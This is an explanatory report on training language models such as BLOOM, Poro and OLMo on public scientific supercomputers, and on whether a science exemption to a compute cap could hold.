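# Language models trained on public scientific supercomputers, and whether a compute cap could exempt them

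## How supercomputers train language models, and what a science exemption would be

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which its builders tune on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well. The same model can then answer questions, translate or write code. A model trained on broad text that serves many tasks is a general model, whatever purpose its builders state. A domain model covers one scientific field, such as weather or protein structure.

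Companies train most of the well-known general models in data centres that they own or rent. Since 2021, researchers have also trained some on public supercomputers. Governments mainly pay for these machines, and researchers apply to use them. An early example is Poro, a model for Finnish, English and computer code trained on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland.

Some proposals for governing AI would limit how much computing can be used to train a model, or how many AI chips anyone can own. Such a limit would also affect climate science and materials research, which use the same chips, so its drafters may want to exempt science. What the exemption would allow depends on who gets time on scientific supercomputers, what their chips can do, and how much computing it takes to train a model.

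### Who pays, and who gets time

In Europe the main buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. Under the original text of its 2021 regulation, on EUR-Lex, the EU contributes up to €3.08 billion if the participating states at least match its contribution. JUPITER, the German machine that became Europe's fastest in 2025, was also jointly funded. EuroHPC owns it and paid half, and the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). In the United States the Department of Energy runs the two largest machines for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne.

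Researchers normally apply for time on these machines rather than buying it. If their proposal succeeds, they receive an allocation, which the centres count in node-hours or GPU-hours. A node is one of the machine's servers, and it usually holds several accelerators, which are chips for large parallel calculations. The most common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

The biggest American programme, INCITE, allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora and accepts applicants from any country. According to INCITE, an international panel judges scientific merit and likely impact, and the computing centres check whether the team can use the machine well. A typical award is 500,000 to 2 million node-hours. OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre that helps run INCITE, reports that the programme received 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours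 in total, and accepted 75. A second programme allocates another 10 to 30% of the time on each machine, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

EuroHPC works in much the same way. It controls 35% to 50% of the time on its machines, depending on their class, and doesn't charge for open research, but users must submit a report and acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

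AI projects can still get time on public supercomputers. INCITE explicitly invites them, and OLCF's list of 2026 awards includes a million node-hours on Aurora for models of materials, which would be domain models. Europe goes further. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers six-month allocations for work that includes large language models. EuroHPC JU (2024) launched its "AI Factories", which add AI computing and support staff to its supercomputers, with the stated aim of giving scientists better access to computing for "large-scale training and development of general-purpose AI models". Small companies are also eligible, and LUMI describes one route that gives them up to 50,000 free GPU-hours within four working days and another for larger requests.

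### One chip, two kinds of arithmetic

A computer stores a fractional number in a fixed number of bits. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and others hold its digits. The 64-bit format (FP64) uses 52 bits for the digits, enough for about 16 significant digits in decimal. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for AI, uses only 7 bits for the digits and keeps two or three significant digits, though it covers the same range of sizes as a 32-bit number.

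A simulation of air or water advances in many small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can pile up. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes 64-bit arithmetic as the scientists' standard because it makes robust results comparatively easy to get. It is not always necessary, though. In one set of tests the paper reviews, 32-bit arithmetic was enough for most smooth flows but not for all turbulent ones. Language models can be trained with much less precise numbers because training consists of a very long series of small, noisy corrections. A chip can also do many more 16-bit operations per second than 64-bit ones.

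Both jobs still rely on multiplying large matrices, and chip makers equip accelerators with circuits that do this in several formats. LUMI's *GPU nodes* describes the matrix units of its AMD MI250X chips as serving both scientific computing and AI. The table gives peak speeds in TFLOP/s, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. The MI250X figures come from AMD (2022) and the others from *SGEMM-cube* (2025). The last column is calculated from these figures by division.

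| Accelerator | 64-bit | 16-bit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 9.7 | 312 | 32 |
| AMD MI250X | 47.9 | 383 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 989 | 29 |
| AMD MI300X | 81 | 1,307 | 16 |

A laboratory that buys any of these chips for their 64-bit speed also gets 8 to 32 times that speed in the format AI training uses. (The MI250X's matrix units double its 64-bit speed, which halves the ratio for that chip.) JUPITER's roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips reach one exaFLOP/s, a billion billion operations per second, on the usual supercomputing measure. EuroHPC JU puts their AI speed at up to 80 exaFLOP/s, but that figure assumes 8-bit numbers and matrices with many zeros, and a training run reaches a much lower speed.

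Chipmakers have begun to design different chips for the two uses. Nvidia's B300 reaches only 1.3 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, and AMD's upcoming MI455X about 5. AMD has also announced a sister chip for science, the MI430X, which it rates at 288 TFLOP/s. A rule that let laboratories buy only the science chip would not keep them from training language models, because heise online's *Back to basics* reports that the MI430X also has AI units, though fewer than the MI455X.

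Researchers also dispute whether science needs its own chips. Software can emulate a 64-bit matrix multiplication by cutting each number into low-precision slices, multiplying the slices on the AI units and adding up the products. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) promotes this approach and says that the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme of AI for science, has named it as a fallback. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, profiled 47 workloads from eleven scientific applications and benchmarks. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of the field, because most simulation code does not consist of large, dense matrix products. Emulation also took up to about three times the memory in their tests. They work for AMD, which sells 64-bit chips, but many of the programs they profiled are public,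 so a rival could repeat the count. The outcome hardly matters for a limit on AI chips, because laboratories will buy AI chips if emulation works and 64-bit chips that can still train models if it fails.

### From text to model

The builders first collect and filter text, and a program splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model is given a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make that token more likely. Together, these directions form the gradient, which an optimiser uses to adjust the parameters before the next batch of text. A team can also take a model that someone else has pretrained and train it further on new text, for example to add a language,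 which is called continued pretraining.

A large model does not fit on one chip. Kallio (2024), in *How LLM models are trained on LUMI?*, uses the example of a model with 140 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the parameters alone fill 280 gigabytes. LUMI's software treats half an MI250X as one GPU, with 64 gigabytes of memory, so at least five GPUs are needed to hold them. Training also requires memory for the gradient and the optimiser's running values. A common recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter in total, which would raise the count to 35 GPUs.

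Engineers divide the work in three ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the text. After every step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. Under ideal conditions, N groups can train the model almost N times as fast as one, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Each group still needs enough memory to hold a full copy, so tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips then combine their partial results. *ReaL* (2024) notes that doing this in every layer requires heavy communication between chips.

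For that reason, the chips that share a layer should sit in the same node, as *DataStates-LLM* (2024) also recommends for servers with Nvidia's A100. On LUMI, for example, the two halves of an MI250X exchange up to 400 gigabytes per second and neighbouring chips in a node exchange 100 or 200, while each chip's link to the rest of the machine carries 25 in each direction.

Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to successive chips. The batch is split into small portions, so later chips can work on one portion while earlier chips start the next. Some chips still stand idle while the pipeline fills and drains, a loss that Nvidia's *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) aims to avoid. Large runs often combine all three methods. Poro's builders split the work with a heavily modified version of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for this purpose. Supercomputers suit this work because big simulations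 also spread over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so their designers paid for fast networks long before anyone wanted to train a language model on them.

When thousands of chips run for weeks, something will break, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's values from which training can resume. Public machines usually limit how long a single job may run, so a team splits the training into many jobs, each starting from the previous job's checkpoint. A checkpoint is also a working but unfinished model, and its owner can copy it to another machine and continue training there.

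Post-training turns the text predictor into something people can use. Kallio distinguishes fine-tuning, which uses a much smaller dataset to adapt the model to a purpose, from instruct-tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones.

### Counting the compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into a model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the standard estimate is

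training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, or four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms and the computation used to generate text during reinforcement learning.

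A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of its many blocks, and only the parameters active for that token count toward training compute. A sparse model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token to train as a dense model with 10 billion, but it still needs memory for all 100 billion.

To convert compute into time, divide by the speed of the whole set of chips:

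time in seconds ≈ training compute ÷ (accelerators × FLOP/s that each one sustains)

A hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A thousand accelerators that each sustain 10^14 FLOP/s would together deliver 10^17 FLOP/s and finish the training run in 600,000 seconds, or about seven days.

A run's sustained speed is always below the peak, and the fraction of the peak it achieves is its utilisation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts utilisation at 40 to 70% for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. The 10^14 in the example is modest, at about a quarter of the 16-bit peak of an MI250X and a tenth of an H100's. At 40% utilisation, a thousand H100s would finish the example run in 42 hours. At the top end, NVIDIA reports 13.0 exaFLOP/s sustained on 12,288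 of its GB300 chips for a sparse model of 2 trillion parameters. The example run would take 77 minutes at that rate, although a model that small could hardly keep that many chips busy.

The seven-day run uses about 167,000 accelerator-hours, or 42,000 node-hours on nodes with four accelerators, like LUMI's. Scientists can apply for between 20,000 and 1.8 million node-hours through Regular Access, EuroHPC's route for large research projects, according to IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). By size alone, the invented model would be a small request.

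### What a cap limits, and what an exemption would lift

A compute cap forbids training above a set amount of compute or limits the supply of accelerators. Some laws and treaty drafts already contain thresholds in FLOP. A science exemption would free scientific institutions or scientific work from part of such a cap. It could lift the limit on obtaining accelerators, the limit on training, or both.

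Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cap forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and ownership of more than 1,000 accelerators. A laboratory exempt only from the ownership limit buys 10,000 accelerators for climate research. At 10^14 FLOP/s each, they could reach the training limit in under 12 days, so enforcing that limit would require someone to know what the machine is running. If the laboratory were instead exempt only from the training limit, it could train a model of any size, but its 1,000 accelerators would need 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The shortage of chips would slow it down even if nobody monitored its work.

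A physicist who only runs simulations needs the first exemption but not the second. If public supercomputers ran only simulations, a drafter could grant the first, withhold the second and expect little trouble. But the same machines also train language models, under programmes that invite such work. Reviewers for these programmes assess merit and readiness, and a project to train a general model can meet both criteria as well as a simulation project can. It is therefore unclear whether an exemption for science can hold when the exempt institutions train general models themselves.

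## BLOOM, Poro and Viking on the French and Finnish machines, 2021 to 2025

In 2020 the American company OpenAI trained GPT-3, a general language model with 175 billion parameters. Outside researchers could query it, but OpenAI did not release the parameters, so nobody else could examine the model or adapt it freely. A year later a group of researchers set out to train an open model of the same size on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

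Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that they started the project because only well-funded organisations could afford to train large language models, most of them kept the results private, and most of the models had been trained mainly on English text. Outside China, they count only one non-corporate group, EleutherAI, that was developing large language models before their project started.

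That project, BigScience, began with a grant of computer time from GENCI, the French agency that owns Jean Zay. IDRIS, a computing centre of the national research organisation CNRS, ran the machine. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, and language researchers in France founded the project and soon opened it to others. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly to the text collection, the software or the models.

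BigScience knew its compute budget before it designed BLOOM. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for the model that would make the best use of a million hours on Nvidia's A100. At half the chip's peak speed, that is about 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP. With a fixed budget, a team can train a bigger model or use more text, and BigScience chose a very big model, with 176 billion parameters. It trained BLOOM on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, or about 341 billion tokens.

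During BLOOM's training run, other researchers published evidence that large models needed far more text for their size than developers had been using. BigScience responded by repeating 25 billion tokens, which brought the total to 366 billion, or about two tokens per parameter. The revised advice was closer to 20, which would have required some 3.5 trillion tokens and almost ten times the compute, more than the grant could have covered.

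### The run on Jean Zay

Before the final run, the team tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on older Nvidia V100 chips, but the training repeatedly broke down beyond recovery. Le Scao and colleagues suspect the cause was the standard 16-bit number format used in those runs, whose narrow range can make large values overflow. The A100 also supports BF16, which has a much wider range. The team used BF16 for most of the final run and 32-bit numbers for a few sensitive steps, and the instability went away.

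The final run used 384 A100s in 48 nodes, with four more nodes in reserve. It lasted about three and a half months and took 1,082,990 GPU-hours. That total matches 416 GPUs running for 108 days, so it probably includes the reserve. One or two GPUs failed each week. The system replaced the broken node with one from the reserve, and because the software saved a checkpoint every three hours, little work was lost. Software faults were more disruptive, as a bug that froze data loading and a shortage of disk space stopped the run for five to ten hours at a time. The model's error jumped once but soon recovered.

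Training BLOOM took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula, more than GPT-3's roughly 3.2 × 10^23. Each A100 reached 156 TFLOP/s in the fastest configuration, half its peak. Dividing the training compute by all the GPU-hours gives an average of about 99 TFLOP/s, or 32% of peak. Idle reserve nodes and stoppages explain part of the difference.

The final run was also only part of the project's computing. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that it caused about 37% of the project's carbon emissions from computation, with the rest coming from smaller models, trial runs and evaluation. Emissions are a rough proxy for FLOP, but a rule that counts only the final run would probably miss more than half of the compute a project like this uses.

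On HELM, an independent set of English tests, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, the model that had inspired it, and less accurate than newer models such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On several English classification tasks, BLOOM did little better than guessing when given no worked example. With one example, it matched or beat OPT, Meta's model of nearly the same size, on every task in the comparison. BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, while a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model for code, solved 28.8%.

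BLOOM's ability also varied by language. It translated well between widely used languages, though a specialised system did better from English to French. That system scored 43.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and BLOOM scored 34.2. BLOOM was nearly useless for translating between Swahili and Yoruba because its training text contained so little of either.

BigScience then fine-tuned BLOOM on a large collection of tasks in many languages to produce BLOOMZ, which did much better when the prompt contained no examples. The fine-tuning used at most 13 billion tokens and less than 4% of the original training compute, and performance levelled off well before the end. Anyone who had downloaded BLOOM could have done the same with a small allocation of supercomputer time.

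BLOOM's parameters are free to download, under a licence that forbids 13 kinds of use. GENCI's grant therefore supported a model that people with no connection to French science could run and modify.

### TurkuNLP and the Finnish pilot

Finnish was not among BLOOM's 46 languages. Fewer than six million people speak it as their first language, and it makes up less than 1% of the large public collections of web text. In 2022 TurkuNLP, a language-technology group at the University of Turku, received time on LUMI to build Finnish models. CSC, Finland's national computing centre for science, runs LUMI in Kajaani. The project was one of almost thirty that tried out the machine's new GPU section.

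*FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) describes training seven Finnish models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It also describes continuing the pretraining of BLOOM on a mixture of its original training text and Finnish, which produced a model called BLUUMI. The work used up to 192 nodes, or 768 AMD MI250X accelerators, which the software treated as 1,536 devices.

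To test the models, the group machine-translated part of an English test collection into Finnish, corrected the translations by hand and added tasks of its own. The best earlier Finnish model scored 38.5%. The best of the new Finnish-only models scored more than 10 percentage points higher, and BLUUMI more than 20 points higher. BLUUMI, made by continuing BLOOM's pretraining to add Finnish, also outscored the original BLOOM by 12 to 18 points on the Finnish tasks, and its English results did not differ significantly from BLOOM's.

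The group was short of text for its Finnish-only models. It gathered web pages, news archives, discussion forums and e-books, including copyrighted material from the National Library of Finland that it could not pass on. The collection came to 38 billion tokens, with the better sources counted more than once. To train each model on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, the group had to repeat the collection about eight times. The model with 13 billion parameters then scored worse than the one with 8 billion. Luukkonen and colleagues suspect that the larger model memorised the repeated text, and they put the useful limit for a Finnish-only model at around 10 billion parameters.

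LUMI removed the group's shortage of computing power. Sampo Pyysalo, a member of the group, said that on smaller machines they would still have been calculating in 2025. The next obstacle was a shortage of Finnish text, which more chips could not fix. Filip Ginter, one of the group's professors, said in LUMI's *Research group created the largest Finnish language model ever* (2023) that there is not enough digital Finnish to train a model of more than 100 billion parameters on Finnish alone.

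The group soon received more computing time. A follow-up project on how translations and other languages could help Finnish models got 2 million GPU-hours from Finland's share of LUMI. High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), an EU-funded project to build models for all EU languages, got 3 million. Each grant was at least twice the budget BigScience had designed BLOOM around, though the hours were on different chips.

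### Moving the software to AMD chips

Most software for training language models was built for Nvidia hardware. Much of its speed comes from kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator itself, which were written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. LUMI's chips cannot run CUDA and use AMD's counterpart, ROCm.

The group started from Megatron-DeepSpeed, the software used to train BLOOM. Its upper layer, the common machine-learning toolkit PyTorch, caused the least trouble because it already supported ROCm, and ordinary PyTorch programs usually run unchanged on AMD chips. The custom kernels needed conversion. According to LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of >100B parameters*, AMD supplies a tool that translates CUDA code into AMD's own dialect of C++, but a translated kernel may still be slow until someone tunes it for the new chip.

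Communication between chips also needed work. Nvidia chips exchange data through a library called NCCL, and AMD's equivalent is RCCL. On LUMI, RCCL also needs a plug-in to use the fast network that connects the nodes. Without it, the chips would exchange gradients over a slower path, and with more than a thousand chips, they would be idle much of the time.

Ginter recalled that the optimisation took a lot of time. LUMI's support staff, AMD and Hugging Face all helped, and an AMD engineer is a co-author of the FinGPT paper. The group eventually got about 75 to 80% of the performance it had thought achievable, which Pyysalo considered decent for such a new machine. The group published the adapted software, so later teams did not have to repeat the work.

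### Poro 34B

The next model tested the idea behind the follow-up grant, that other languages could make up for missing Finnish. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The team left out the library's texts for copyright reasons, so only 32 billion Finnish tokens were available. They repeated these four times, since earlier research had found that repetition quickly loses its value after that, which brought Finnish to about 13% of the training. English made up a little over half and computer code almost a third. The remaining 8 billion tokens, under 1%, were pairs of English and Finnish sentences laid out as translation exercises, meant to help the model connect the two languages.

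Training began in September 2023 on 128 nodes with a total of 512 MI250X accelerators, each of which counted as two devices in software. The team split each layer between two devices and grouped the layers into four successive stages, so each copy of the model took eight devices, the number in one LUMI node. The 128 copies processed different text, for a total of 4.2 million tokens per step.

The whole run took 2.05 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, about half of BLOOM's compute. The system processed 174,378 tokens per second. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens takes 66 days without interruption, or about 816,000 accelerator-hours.

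The run's utilisation depends on which operations are counted. Luukkonen and colleagues report 49,618 TFLOP/s for the whole system, or 97 per accelerator, which is 25% of the MI250X's peak. Calculating the speed from the tokens processed per second, at six operations per parameter and token, gives only about 35,800 TFLOP/s, or 18% of the peak. Most of the gap comes from activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when they are needed for the gradient. This adds about two operations per parameter and token, so the chips perform about eight instead of the six in the formula for training compute. Inferring training compute from the chips' activity would therefore overestimate it by about a third in this case.

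The next table gives the average scores from Luukkonen and colleagues' tests. Llama 33B is Meta's model, and MPT and Falcon are other open models of similar size trained mainly on English. StarCoder is a code model, and FinGPT 8B is the better of the two largest Finnish-only models from the pilot.

| Model | Finnish | English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 66.3 | 50.6 | 41.8 |
| FinGPT 8B | 49.7 | 31.5 | – |
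| Llama 33B | 53.4 | 60.0 | 37.7 |
| MPT 30B | 53.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 42.6 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| StarCoder | 45.6 | 35.4 | 49.1 |

Poro clearly leads in Finnish, and it overtook the best FinGPT model within the first tenth of its training. Its English is about level with MPT's and Falcon's, though both were trained on a trillion tokens of mostly English text and Poro on little more than half as much English.

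The Finnish column is an imperfect guide to how well a model writes Finnish, because Llama and MPT also beat FinGPT there and neither can write decent Finnish. Many of the tasks are multiple-choice questions translated from English, and some are simple arithmetic. Luukkonen and colleagues noticed this and ran a second test. They gave each model 50 Finnish news headlines and 50 thesis titles, had it write five texts for each, and asked GPT-4 which of two models' texts was better Finnish. GPT-4 chose Llama's text over Poro's in at most 2% of cases.

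However, Poro did not beat the older Finnish-only models. With GPT-4 as the judge, news texts by the 13-billion-parameter FinGPT won 53% of pairs and tied in 13%, which leaves Poro about 34%. On thesis titles, FinGPT led 50% to 40%. Luukkonen and colleagues describe the models as roughly on par, which seems generous for the news texts. Training on English and code evidently made Poro better at answering questions in Finnish, but on this evidence it did not make Poro better at writing Finnish than a smaller model trained only on Finnish.

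Poro did best at translation. On a hundred short test sentences, it scored 37.6 from English into Finnish, against 37.3 for Google Translate and 35.3 for GPT-4. The GPT-4 score came from earlier research, and when Luukkonen and colleagues repeated the measurement they got 37.5, so Poro may have no real lead over GPT-4. On a set of more than 11,000 sentences, Poro beat three open translation systems in both directions. Luukkonen and colleagues credit both the translation exercises in its training and its general command of the two languages, but they lacked the resources to test this by training comparison models without each ingredient.

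### A university, a computing centre and a company

Three partners built Poro, according to their *Poro 34B Model Card*: TurkuNLP, the EU-funded HPLT project, and SiloGen, a unit of the Finnish company Silo AI, which builds AI systems for other businesses. CSC provided the computing time, and one of its specialists co-wrote the paper. Five of the paper's eight authors list Silo AI as an employer or affiliation. AMD, which made the chips used to train Poro, bought Silo AI in 2024.

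The partners released Poro under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. Unlike BLOOM's licence, it does not list forbidden uses. A company could therefore build a product on Poro without applying for time on a public machine. Silo AI had also gained experience in large-scale training that it could use in its own business. The project was still scientific, since the team published its method, code and data sources and answered a research question about small languages. But the same run was both public research and a company's product development, so whoever applied a science exemption based on purpose would have to decide which description counts.

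Luukkonen and colleagues considered the dangers of releasing Poro and concluded that a model of this size "does not represent new frontier capability". Training Poro took about two thirds as much compute as GPT-3 had three years earlier, which supports their conclusion.

### How far LUMI could scale

Training Poro had used 128 of the 2,978 nodes in LUMI's GPU section. Väinö Hatanpää of CSC, who had worked on Poro, then tested how training would run on far more of the machine, and LUMI published the results. In this scaling test, he measured speed without training a model to completion. He chose a model of 140 billion parameters, near the upper end of what teams were training on LUMI, and took most of the settings from the models that were to follow Poro.

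The first experiment increased the amount of text per step along with the number of nodes. This kept each chip's work the same at every size, so a drop in speed would suggest that the network was the cause. Speed hardly dropped, and Hatanpää estimated that communication took at most a few per cent of the time.

The second experiment, a harder test, kept each step at 3.9 million tokens while the number of nodes grew from 48 to 768. This resembles a real project, because using too many tokens per step reduces how much a model learns from each one. At 48 nodes, each MI250X ran at 161 TFLOP/s, 42% of its peak. At 768 nodes, with 3,072 accelerators, each ran at 80% of that speed, for a combined rate of about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

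The lost fifth came mainly from chips standing idle while the eight-stage pipeline filled and drained. With 48 nodes, each copy of the model had 128 small portions of text to pass through the pipeline, which kept the chips busy most of the time. With 768 nodes, each copy had only eight portions.

Hatanpää also tried to use all of LUMI, but a fault in PyTorch made jobs with so many devices unreliable to start. The largest job he could launch dependably used 768 nodes. He had projected that the whole machine could train a model of 500 billion parameters at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, but he could not test this. Someone may fix a software bug like this within weeks, so it is a poor reason to assume that a machine cannot do a large run.

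The test also doesn't show exactly what a real run would have achieved, because it used sequence parallelism, a technique that conflicted with other settings in the training software. LUMI advised users against it until someone found the cause. Poro's 97 TFLOP/s per accelerator is a more cautious guide to what a team could sustain for weeks with 2023 software.

### OLMo: the same model on two makers' chips

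Small differences in arithmetic or software could add up over months and make a model trained on AMD chips worse. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, tested this most directly. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice. One run used up to 256 nodes of LUMI, and the other used 216 Nvidia A100s that MosaicML provided. Both runs processed the text in the same order. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models performed almost identically on the institute's tests.

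By the formula, each run had used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP by that point. The comparison shows little about which chip was faster, because the two clusters differed greatly in size, but it does settle the question of quality for models of this kind. A limit on accelerators that covered only Nvidia's chips would still have allowed the same model to be trained on LUMI.

The institute released OLMo's parameters along with the complete training text, the code, the logs and more than 500 checkpoints, so other researchers can reconstruct which text the model was trained on at each step. Groeneveld and colleagues wanted others to study OLMo itself, for example to investigate how training text affects what a model can do. This gives OLMo a stronger scientific case than most general models have. But it is still a general model. Its average score on eight common tests was 69.3, close to the 70.5 of Meta's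 Llama 2 of the same size, and the institute also turned it into a chat assistant.

The institute got its time on LUMI through a partnership with AMD and CSC. AMD had an interest in showing that its chips could train language models as well as Nvidia's. An American institute therefore did its training on a European public machine with the chipmaker's help, which is different from a national laboratory serving its own scientists.

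### Viking, Poro 2 and inherited compute

Poro's builders then developed Viking, a family of models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters for Finnish, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic, English and code. They planned to train the models on 2 trillion tokens, twice as many as for Poro. At that count, the largest version requires about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than BLOOM. Other groups also continued to train models on LUMI, and the European project OpenEuroLLM has an allocation there.

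For Poro 2, in 2025, the team continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 instead of starting from random parameters as before. It used about 165 billion tokens of Finnish, English, code and mathematics. The TurkuNLP group had also continued the pretraining of BLOOM in the pilot, but Llama 3.1 was a much stronger model to start from, and the further training improved its Finnish.

The method takes little compute for the team that uses it. For the larger version of Poro 2, with 70 billion parameters, the new training takes 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of what the original Poro took. At the original Poro's speed on 512 accelerators, it would last about 22 days. But Poro 2 also depends on all of Meta's earlier training of the starting model, which covered roughly 15 trillion tokens and took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table below separates the new training from Meta's, using the standard formula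 throughout.

| Model | New training (FLOP) | Inherited (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | none | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Poro 34B | 2.1 × 10^23 | none | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Viking 33B | 4.0 × 10^23 | none | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Poro 2 8B | 7.9 × 10^21 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| Poro 2 70B | 6.9 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

Only about 1% of the larger Poro 2's compute came from its Finnish builders. This new training used less compute than the original Poro did, but the model's total compute is about 31 times the original's. The total is the better guide to what the model can do, because it retains the abilities it gained from Meta's training.

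BLUUMI is a milder case. If its extra text came to 40 billion tokens, about the size of the group's Finnish collection, the new training would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about nine days on 192 nodes at the speed each accelerator later reached with Poro. BLOOM itself had taken nine times as much compute, on a different public machine in another country. LUMI's records alone would therefore cover about a tenth of the total compute.

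Whoever drafts a compute cap has to choose between these ways of counting. If the cap counts only new training, developers can get around it by taking turns. One trains a model to just below the limit and publishes it, a second continues from there, and so on. Continued pretraining is also hard to distinguish from resuming an interrupted run, since both involve loading saved parameters and training on more text. A developer continuing someone else's model may lack the optimiser's saved values and may choose different text, but a developer who wanted to split a single large run in two could easily discard those values and change the text.

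Counting total compute closes this gap but creates another problem. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, any further training of the larger Llama 3.1 to add Finnish would be illegal, because Meta's share of the compute is already six times the limit. The 8-billion-parameter version would still be allowed. A university that wanted to add a small language would therefore have to use a weaker model, even though adding it to the stronger one would take less compute than Poro did and anyone could still download the stronger model.

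A laboratory that continues training another developer's model also needs that developer's records to count the total compute. Meta disclosed how much text it used to train Llama, so anyone can estimate Llama's share. If the developer of an open-weight model publishes only the weights, the laboratory can measure its own compute exactly but may not know whether the total is legal.

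## Trillion-parameter tests and AuroraGPT, 2022 to 2026

In a scaling test like Väinö Hatanpää's on LUMI, a team stops the training program after a few steps, when the parameters have barely moved from their random starting values. To get a trained model, the team would have to keep the same program running for hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens.

Hatanpää's first experiment was a weak-scaling test, in which the work grew with the number of chips. The second was a strong-scaling test, in which the total work stayed fixed. Weak scaling usually gives better figures because the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

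Between 2022 and 2024, researchers in China and the United States ran tests on supercomputers using models with a trillion or more parameters. These tests are good evidence of what the machines can do, but the models used in them are easy to mistake for finished ones.

### BaGuaLu on the Sunway machine

In *BAGUALU*, Ma, He and Qiu (2022) presented a system for training very large models on the newest of China's Sunway supercomputers, using more than 37 million processor cores. They reported that it could train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, and that it could also train models with 174 trillion parameters, about the number of synapses in the human brain.

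The South China Morning Post reported that the team had used the machine to train a model with 174 trillion parameters, and it listed self-driving cars and facial recognition among the potential uses. But Ma and colleagues claimed only that the system could train a model of that size. If all 174 trillion parameters were active for every token, training on a trillion tokens would take about 10^27 FLOP, or 33 years at 10^18 FLOP/s. A sparse model would need much less compute, but its parameter count would mostly reflect how much memory it needs, which is 348 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

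Ma and colleagues attribute the system's speed to code written for the hardware inside each node and to combining different ways of dividing the work between nodes. This suggests the main obstacles were the unusual processors and the communication between them.

Sparse models also slow down when many tokens go to the same block of the model. The chips that hold the block are overloaded, their memory use jumps, and the other chips wait. A later system, *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), addresses this problem. In tests on 128 to 12,288 GPUs, it averaged 32.9% of peak speed and was about 1.13 times as fast as the better of two rival systems. At the largest size it sustained 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, twice the speed reported for the Sunway machine four years earlier.

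### A trillion parameters on Frontier

At Oak Ridge, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, looked for the best way to train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They said they did not intend to train the models to completion. Frontier uses the same AMD MI250X accelerators as LUMI, so the team faced much the same porting work as the Finnish group. It also had to precompile some components that would not build during a run.

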